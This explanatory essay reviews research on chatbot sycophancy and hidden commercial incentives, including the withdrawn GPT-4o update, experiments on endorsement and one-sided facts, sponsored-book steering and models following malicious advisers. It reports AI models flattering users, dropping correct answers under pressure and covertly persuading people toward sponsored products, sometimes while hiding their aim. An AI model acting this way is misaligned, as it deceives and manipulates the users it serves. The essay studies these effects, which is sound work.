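Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, removed the flatterer's motive. Their 41 participants played a guessing game with a computer. The program tried to identify an animal, and the participants suggested questions that would help it in later rounds. After each suggestion, the computer displayed a comment.

One group received praise that they understood to be sincere, meaning it reflected the quality of their suggestions. A second group also received praise but knew it had no connection with what they had written. The third group received generic feedback with no praise.

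Compared with the third group, the people who received meaningless praise were in a better mood, thought they had performed better, enjoyed the interaction more and thought more highly of the computer. Their responses were much like those of the people who believed their praise was sincere.

The praise was equally likely after good and bad suggestions, so it should not have affected what participants thought of their performance. They had a complete and innocent explanation for it that had nothing to do with their ability, yet they still thought they had done better. So the lack of a visible motive can't be the whole reason flattery works.

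The experiment had only about 14 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between meaningless and sincere praise, and it can't show that the two work equally well. Also, no participant dealt with a computer that stood to gain from flattery. The results are therefore good evidence that pleasure can be enough for flattery to work, but they don't show how much a visible motive would have weakened the effect.

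People may also think less about why a computer praises them. Mishra (2024), in *AI's Honey Trap*, cites his own 2006 experiment on praise and blame from computers. Participants tended to take a computer's feedback at face value, whereas a pupil whose teacher praises him lavishly for solving an easy problem may infer that the teacher has a low opinion of him. If that holds for chatbots, the shopper may never consider whether the chatbot has a motive.

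### How training rewards agreement

The 1997 computer praised people because the experimenters had written its compliments. A language model can learn to compliment people through training, without anyone writing the compliments. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise its user even when that makes its answers less accurate.

Flattery with nothing to gain can arise when developers train a model on people's ratings. Suppose a user writes that any dehumidifier will work in a cold room, and raters compare an answer that agrees with her to one that politely corrects her. To use invented numbers, if 20% of raters know that some dehumidifiers ice up in the cold, they will choose the correction. If 70% of the others prefer the answer that agrees, it wins 56% of the comparisons, and training will make the model more likely to agree with such claims. The correction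 would win most comparisons only if more than about 29% of raters knew about icing. Like some other trained habits, this agreement can look like a motive from outside.

According to the summary in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that real human preference data can favour responses that agree with the user even when those responses are no more truthful.

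A well-known case began two years later, on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version aimed to please users not only with flattery but also by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

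OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the company sided with the users. What it saw after the release led OpenAI to change the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

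The trial users and the public may have reacted differently because they were judging different things. People give one warm answer a thumbs-up, but if they get the same warmth for a good idea and a terrible one, they learn that it doesn't depend on the quality of the idea. Comparing answers this way might be the shopper's best defence, but she would have to ask about a plan she knew was bad.

### How sycophantic models are now

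Sycophancy didn't end with the withdrawn update. Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with no special instructions and with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, to be gently supportive, or to agree even at the expense of the facts. They checked whether it accepted a user's assumptions without question, and whether it told each party to a quarrel that they were not in the wrong. They also measured how often its final answer was right after a simulated user had repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong one.

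| Instructions to the model | Accepted the user's assumptions | Sided with both parties | Right answers after pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 20.3% | 19.4% | 81.9% |
| None | 50.5% | 24.6% | 59.6% |
| Be gently supportive | 58.8% | 40.7% | 44.7% |
| Agree at any cost | 71.6% | 62.7% | 8.7% |

All four versions did about equally well on a standard knowledge test without any pressure, scoring between 53% and 54.3%, but the agreeable versions changed their answers more readily when challenged. A shopper who objects to a correct answer could therefore get such a model to abandon it, and then take the change as confirmation that she had been right.

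The rate also depends on the subject. Willison, a programmer and blogger, quotes a 2026 analysis by Anthropic of how people ask its model Claude for personal guidance. Sycophantic behaviour stood out in conversations about spirituality (38%) and relationships (25%). Users can seldom look up the right answer on these subjects, and they usually have strong feelings about it.

### Conviction and making amends

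Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how AI flattery affects people in a quarrel. They first tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of the cases where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

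The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. All participants rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table gives the average difference that an endorsing reply made.

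| Experiment | Participants | How right they felt | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's supposed author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, where people knew the other person and had presumably partly made up their minds already. Even so, a point on a seven-point scale is a lot for one conversation. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

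Every comparison was with a disapproving reply, so these differences don't measure the effect of endorsement alone. Some of the gap may have come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, explaining that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

Participants also trusted the endorsing model more, rating both its ability and its integrity 6% to 9% higher, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. So they credited it with knowledge as well as good intentions, although it had only taken their side.

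A warm, human-like tone did not change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so any pleasure involved came from hearing that they were right rather than from friendly wording. Participants considered the supposed human more trustworthy than the AI, but the endorsement affected them just as much when they thought an AI had written it. If people believed flattery mainly because a machine has no motive, we might have expected the AI label to strengthen the effect. But this is a weak test because, as in the earlier experiments with labels, the supposed human had nothing to gain either.

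### One-sided facts

A listener may also become more certain because an agreeable source gives her reasons. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, using three experiments in which 3,285 people talked to chatbots about political issues. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, one that questioned them, or one with no special instructions, while a control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second, with 1,019 people, covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

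Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeable one did the reverse. Agreeable chatbots also raised people's opinion of their own intelligence, empathy and other traits.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's side. Others validated the participant or disagreed without giving any facts. One-sided facts were the main reason participants became more extreme and certain, while validation affected how much they enjoyed the conversation.

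This result is the most useful for telling the explanations apart because it separates two effects. Pleasure seems to explain why people like an agreeable chatbot and choose it again, much as Gordon found that flattery increases liking more than it improves evaluations. Pleasure explains less of why people become surer of their opinions. They seem to need something that looks like evidence for that, and a sycophantic model can supply it without saying anything false.

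*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI (2026)* explains how true examples can mislead a sensible person. In its experiment, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with help from an AI. Suppose someone thinks the rule is "each number is two more than the last", but it is really "each number is larger than the last". She asks for examples, and the model bases them on her guess, giving 4, 6, 8 and then 11, 13, 15. Both examples also fit the real rule, so neither is false.

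If she assumes the model drew its examples at random, they look like strong evidence. If only one in ten sequences that fit the real rule would go up in twos, each example multiplies the odds on her guess by ten, and two examples multiply them by a hundred. But a model that chose examples to suit her guess would have offered the same ones under either rule, so she should have learned nothing from them. In the experiment, an ordinary chatbot left people about as overconfident as one instructed to confirm their guesses. People who saw an unbiased selection of examples discovered the rule about five times as often.

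The shopper could get the same treatment if she asked why a particular dehumidifier would be a good choice. Every feature listed in the answer might be real, but she would need to notice that the answer covered only advantages because of how she had phrased the question.

### Whether agreement looks impartial

Two research teams found that participants did not judge chatbots less objective for agreeing with them. Rathje and colleagues' participants considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. According to the United Nations University, participants in Cheng and colleagues' research rated the two kinds of model as equally objective and often called the endorsing one "fair" or "honest".

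This is odd given the research in which students thought a lawyer insincere because he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear. The difference may be that the students were judging a speech to somebody else. When a source panders to the listener herself, its answer matches what she already believes, and Collins and colleagues found that people tend to rate a source higher for saying what they expect. She can therefore overrate the source even if she isn't vain.

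Users know about sycophancy in general. Dan Jurafsky, one of Cheng's co-authors, told Stanford Report that the team was surprised that people didn't realise it was making them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. Fortune (2026) reports his view that a model's answers affect people even when they recognise it as sycophantic. Knowing that chatbots flatter people is evidently different from noticing that a particular answer is flattery, and perhaps even noticing doesn't stop it from working, as with the students and the department store.

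In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, endorsement had a stronger effect on people who thought the source was more objective. This fits the idea that praise works better when no motive is visible, but people may instead have thought the source was objective because its reply had convinced them.

Not every experiment has found that agreement changes minds. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of their four versions of the model. People changed their ratings in about 37% of discussions, and this rate did not differ significantly between versions. With roughly 50 people per version, the study could have been too small to detect the effects that Rathje and colleagues found in larger experiments. People lost confidence in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first model, compared with 3.6% for the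 model without instructions, though this result was less certain once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested.

Users liked the accuracy-first model less than the model without instructions, rating it 0.78 points lower for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust on five-point scales. The two versions told to be sycophantic did no better than the model without instructions. Perhaps an ordinary model already flatters people about as much as they like. In a separate experiment, 198 people revised emails using the model's feedback, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably between versions of the model. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as its readiness to agree, so people may have disliked the way it disagreed.

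Too much flattery can also backfire. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment in which people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Each chatbot either adapted its opinions to the user's or kept to one position, and either paid compliments or stayed neutral. People were more sceptical of the chatbot that both adapted its opinions and paid compliments, and found it less genuine. It had no product to sell, but it had started to look as though it wanted something, if only to be liked. Jones's dilemma seems to apply again here, with a suspected motive helping to explain the reaction.

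Researchers could test whether the effect of flattery depends more on suspicion of motives or on the pleasure of being praised. They would have a chatbot praise a plan and tell only some participants that the chatbot's owner earns a commission if the plan goes ahead. Half of each group would read praise for their own plan and half for a stranger's. If disclosing the commission made everyone equally doubtful, suspicion of motives would explain most of the effect. If people still believed the praise for their own plans, the pleasure of being praised would explain most of it.

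In the Florida experiment, chatbots that adapted their opinions without paying compliments had the opposite effect, and people found them more genuine. A shopper wary of praise might therefore dismiss "what an excellent plan" but still be misled when the chatbot drops a sound objection because she disagreed.

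## Whether people notice an incentive that is hidden

A shopper can see flattery in an answer, but an undisclosed fee for a recommendation may leave no trace there. She could protect herself by suspecting a fee without any sign of one, but if she suspected every source, she would reject good advice along with bad. The usual remedy is to tell her about the fee.

### When human advisers disclose their interests

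In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment on what happens when advisers disclose a conflict of interest. Participants estimated the value of jars of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who had examined the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. In one version, the second group had to disclose that incentive.

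Participants who learned about the advisers' conflict of interest discounted the advice, but not by enough, because advisers who had disclosed the conflict gave even higher figures than those who had not. Disclosure therefore made participants' estimates worse. Cain and his colleagues suggested that the advisers raised their figures to offset the discount they expected, and that they may have felt freer to mislead people because they had warned them.

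Suppose a used car is worth £5,000. The seller's friend keeps quiet about his interest in the sale and values the car at £5,500, and the buyer believes him. If he has to disclose his interest, he says £6,200 and she takes off £400, so she thinks the car is worth £5,800. She can tell from the disclosure that his figure is probably too high, but not by how much.

Disclosure can also reduce trust in people who have nothing to disclose. Through its Open Payments programme, the American government publishes what drug and device companies pay doctors. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in 2019 that this publicity was associated with lower trust in people's own doctors, whether or not those people knew their doctor had received payments. Some of this wariness may be reasonable, since even a patient who has never looked up her doctor has learned that such payments are common. But being wary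 doesn't help her tell a doctor with a conflict of interest from one without, and she may start to doubt sound advice.

### Advertising in AI assistants

AI companies now have advertisers to please. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, to adults on its free plan and its low-cost Go plan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the conversation and the user's past chats, labels them as sponsored and keeps them visually separate from the answer. It doesn't allow them near topics such as health or politics. By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published in October, reports that ads had reached 89 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers.

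OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* reports that a separate language model summarises the conversation and chooses the advertisement, while another system writes the answer. If this works as described, the shopper might see an advertisement for a dehumidifier next to an answer that no advertiser influenced. But she can't inspect either system, so she has to rely on the company's account.

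In September OpenAI started testing agents that users can talk to after clicking an advertisement. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* calls them Sponsored Agents. Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* reports that OpenAI builds such agents from a business's instructions and product list, and labels them separately. A shopper would be talking to something like a salesman, but it might sound much like the chatbot she had just been using.

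Google announced in 2025 that it would test advertisements "below and integrated into" the answers in AI Mode, its conversational search. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*, reports that Google is now extending them to countries including India, Canada and Nigeria. Google labels each one "Sponsored" and, like OpenAI, says advertising doesn't affect the substance of the answers. However, PPC Land's *Google AI Mode ads blend into answers* describes advertisements that a program writes to suit the user's question and the surrounding answer.

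Anthropic has decided against advertising in its chatbot, Claude. The company's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without advertisers would explore possible causes, while one with advertisers would also have a reason to look for a chance to sell something. If advertising influenced the answer, the user might be unable to tell whether a recommendation had a commercial motive. Anthropic also argues that even separate advertisements would give a company a reason to keep users talking longer. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so the argument suits its interests, but researchers can test whether users can spot a commercial motive.

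### Steering readers towards sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one version, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, it was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. In one of these three, people saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels on the books, while in another the chatbot was told to hide what it was doing.

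Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. Their detection score was the percentage of those books that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. They also chose between keeping their book and taking $1, and could change their minds after the researchers told them about the sponsorship.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score | Change in the share keeping their book after learning the truth |
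|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasive chatbot with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuasive chatbot that hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The persuasive chatbot roughly tripled that rate. Only 22.3% of the people who used it reported any bias, so at least 39% must have chosen a sponsored book without reporting any.

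A few people seem to be suspicious whatever happens. Judging by the detection scores, roughly one in ten noticed a bias on the search page and with the neutral chatbot, but they did little better than chance at saying which books it favoured, so their suspicion wouldn't have helped them choose. The people who noticed that the persuasive chatbot was biased were right about 80% of the books they named, so they had evidently noticed something it did.

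When the chatbot hid its aim, fewer people noticed, but sponsored choices also fell by about a third. This puts some limit on how much a company can steer people without being noticed. The chatbot still led twice as many people to sponsored books as chance would have, and only 14.6% reported any bias.

Checking the chatbot's facts wouldn't have helped much either, because it rarely made outright false claims about the books and mostly chose what to emphasise. It wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and tied the sponsored book more closely to what the reader had said they liked. Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone can make a model's answer more convincing.

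### Why the labels changed so little

The labels and the warning showed people that somebody gained from the recommendation, information that had made participants in Oktar and colleagues' experiments more sceptical. Yet they reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues had planned for enough participants to detect a difference of about 10 points, so the experiment may have missed a modest effect. They also tested the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, on a separate group of people.

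Unlike the advisers with the coin jars, the models behaved much the same with and without disclosure, although they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign that a book was good. So the advisers' extra exaggeration can't be the only reason disclosure fails. People may also correct too little even when disclosure hasn't changed the advice.

Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. This may be partly because the chatbot attached caveats and warnings to unsponsored books far more often than to sponsored ones, and described many unsponsored books in a flat, perfunctory way. These two patterns predicted whether participants chose a sponsored book better than anything the chatbot did to promote the sponsored books. The researchers didn't vary these patterns, so they can't be sure that the patterns caused the choices.

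People may miss an incentive if the label disclosing it is in the wrong place. A "Sponsored" label on one book gives a reader reason to discount the praise for that book, but she may not realise that the sponsorship also explains the warning about the unlabelled book next to it. Similarly, if a chatbot promoting one dehumidifier mentioned that a rival "can be noisy at night", a shopper would probably take this as frankness.

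It is harder to say whether the steering harmed anyone. The share of participants who kept their book instead of taking the dollar ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across groups, with no significant differences. Salvi and colleagues see this as evidence that the models had produced real conviction. But they had chosen the sponsored books at random from titles that matched each reader's request, so a reader steered by the chatbot may have received a book as good as the one she would have chosen herself. A manufacturer, by contrast, might pay for recommendations because its dehumidifier does badly in fair comparisons.

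In all three persuasive versions, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points when they learned what the chatbot had been doing. The drop was similar whether or not they had seen the warning and labels, which suggests that the disclosure had not told them what they wanted to know.

Participants in the experiment chose inexpensive books in a single session. People might be more careful when buying something more expensive, such as a dehumidifier, or might grow more suspicious of a chatbot that kept recommending the same brand. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the same methods could be used for political or financial manipulation, but someone who already holds a political opinion may be harder to steer than someone looking for a novel.

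### Asking in a way that leaves less room for steering

The shopper may be able to reduce the effect of a hidden incentive without detecting it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) starts from an earlier test of 23 models, in which operators gently nudged each model towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most recommended it. The paper then tests 12 models with four short instructions that a user could add to her request. The most effective instruction, apparently the request for a table in the paper's title, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models and to zero across two OpenAI models.

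The paper's success with tables fits how the book chatbots worked. A table has the same columns for every product, so a model can't easily write a paragraph of praise for one and a dull line for another. If one flight costs twice as much as another, the user will see both prices side by side. But these models had only mild instructions, and a company could give firmer ones. Tables also don't prevent errors that have no motive behind them. A mistaken 2°C would look just as authoritative in a column headed "lowest operating temperature".

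The shopper could also compare whole answers. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) studied how 34 regular users recognise "dark patterns" (manipulative design features) by showing them pairs of chatbot conversations, one of which contained such a pattern. The shopper normally sees only one answer, but she could put the same question to another company's chatbot. If the second chatbot recommended a different machine and fairly described the rival to the first chatbot's choice, she would at least know that the difference needed explaining.

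### Asking a machine to judge motives

She could also ask a second model whether somebody might have paid for the advice. The model has no stake in the sale, and it has presumably learned about many sales tactics from its training text. But it would need to be good at judging people's motives.

Wu and colleagues found that models can take a source's motives into account when told what they are. They tested models on stories about credit cards, houses and prescriptions from Oktar and colleagues, who had also built a mathematical model to predict the ratings. Models that answered without first reasoning at length gave ratings that correlated above .9 with people's ratings and above .78 with the mathematical model's predictions. For models built to reason at length, the correlations were lower, ranging from .64 to .87 with people's ratings and from .32 to .72 with the predictions.

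Models' judgements of real sponsored messages from YouTube matched the predictions much less well. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to other information in the messages, which distracted the models from the speaker's motives. The predictions come from a mathematical model that includes only motives, while a real advertisement may also contain useful facts about the product, so a poor match doesn't necessarily mean that the models were gullible. But a reminder to consider the speaker's motives improved the match, so the models had probably been neglecting them.

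These were older models, but newer ones also trust bad advisers. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, on three kinds of task: finding the best deal among real online listings for the same item while avoiding a scam, finding a safe download among websites that carried viruses, and choosing the code that would properly fix a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as an adviser. It knew the right answer, and the researchers had told it either to help or to mislead, but the model doing the task saw only a "suggestion" from an outside adviser.

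Working alone, the models succeeded about 71% of the time on average. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, while malicious advice lowered it to about 31%. On the shopping task, malicious advice lowered their success rate by 46 percentage points. Models that did better alone were not reliably better at resisting malicious advice. With at most ten tasks of each kind, the figures for individual models are rough, but the overall drop is too large to be explained by the small number of tasks.

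The models could evidently tell bad advice from good, but they often failed to act on the difference. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate how useful it would be to follow a suggestion, from −1 to 1, they gave malicious suggestions negative ratings on average and helpful ones positive ratings. The models in *Trust, but Don't Verify* similarly endorsed sources whose statistics they had flagged.

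Robinson and colleagues therefore built a program that collects these ratings from the model and uses Bayes' rule to update an assessment of the adviser. They report that it helps models recover their unaided performance while keeping the benefit of good advice. The program judges the adviser by the quality of each suggestion, so it doesn't have to identify a motive for misleading anyone, and it could in principle also catch an adviser that was merely incompetent.

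A model that does consider motives may interpret them too kindly. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026), models read about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. When the doctor reported this, the models rated him as more concerned for others, less self-interested, and less keen to harm his colleague than people did. For Gemma, the model the researchers studied most closely, the ratings of concern for others differed from people's by about one point on a six-point scale. Four recent Claude models showed much the same pattern.

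To check whether politeness had kept suspicion of the doctor out of Gemma's ratings, Wu and Shi trained simple detectors to recognise signs of each motive in the model's internal activity. They found no hidden suspicion. The detectors picked up little sign of selfish or hostile motives, which matched Gemma's ratings. However, its ratings for duty and concern for others were higher than its internal activity seemed to justify.

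The doctor is invented, so there is no correct answer about his motives, and the models' ratings of him may have been fairer than people's. The models were not generous to everyone. Gemma gave a doctor who stayed silent lower ratings than people did, even for the good motives. The models may also rate a salesman less generously than a whistleblower.

In an earlier study, participants explained in their own words why an insurance employee reported his colleagues for misleading customers. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of them, depending on whom he told, mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues. Gemma mentioned such a wish in at most 1% of its answers. When Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that the employee had a grudge, the figure rose to between 55% and 93%.

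So a model may flag a possible bad motive only when the text contains a reason to suspect one, and an undisclosed fee leaves no such reason in the text. The shopper could get around this by telling the second model to suppose that the manufacturer had paid for the recommendation, and asking which parts of the advice would still be convincing. That might well be useful, but she would first have to think of the fee herself.
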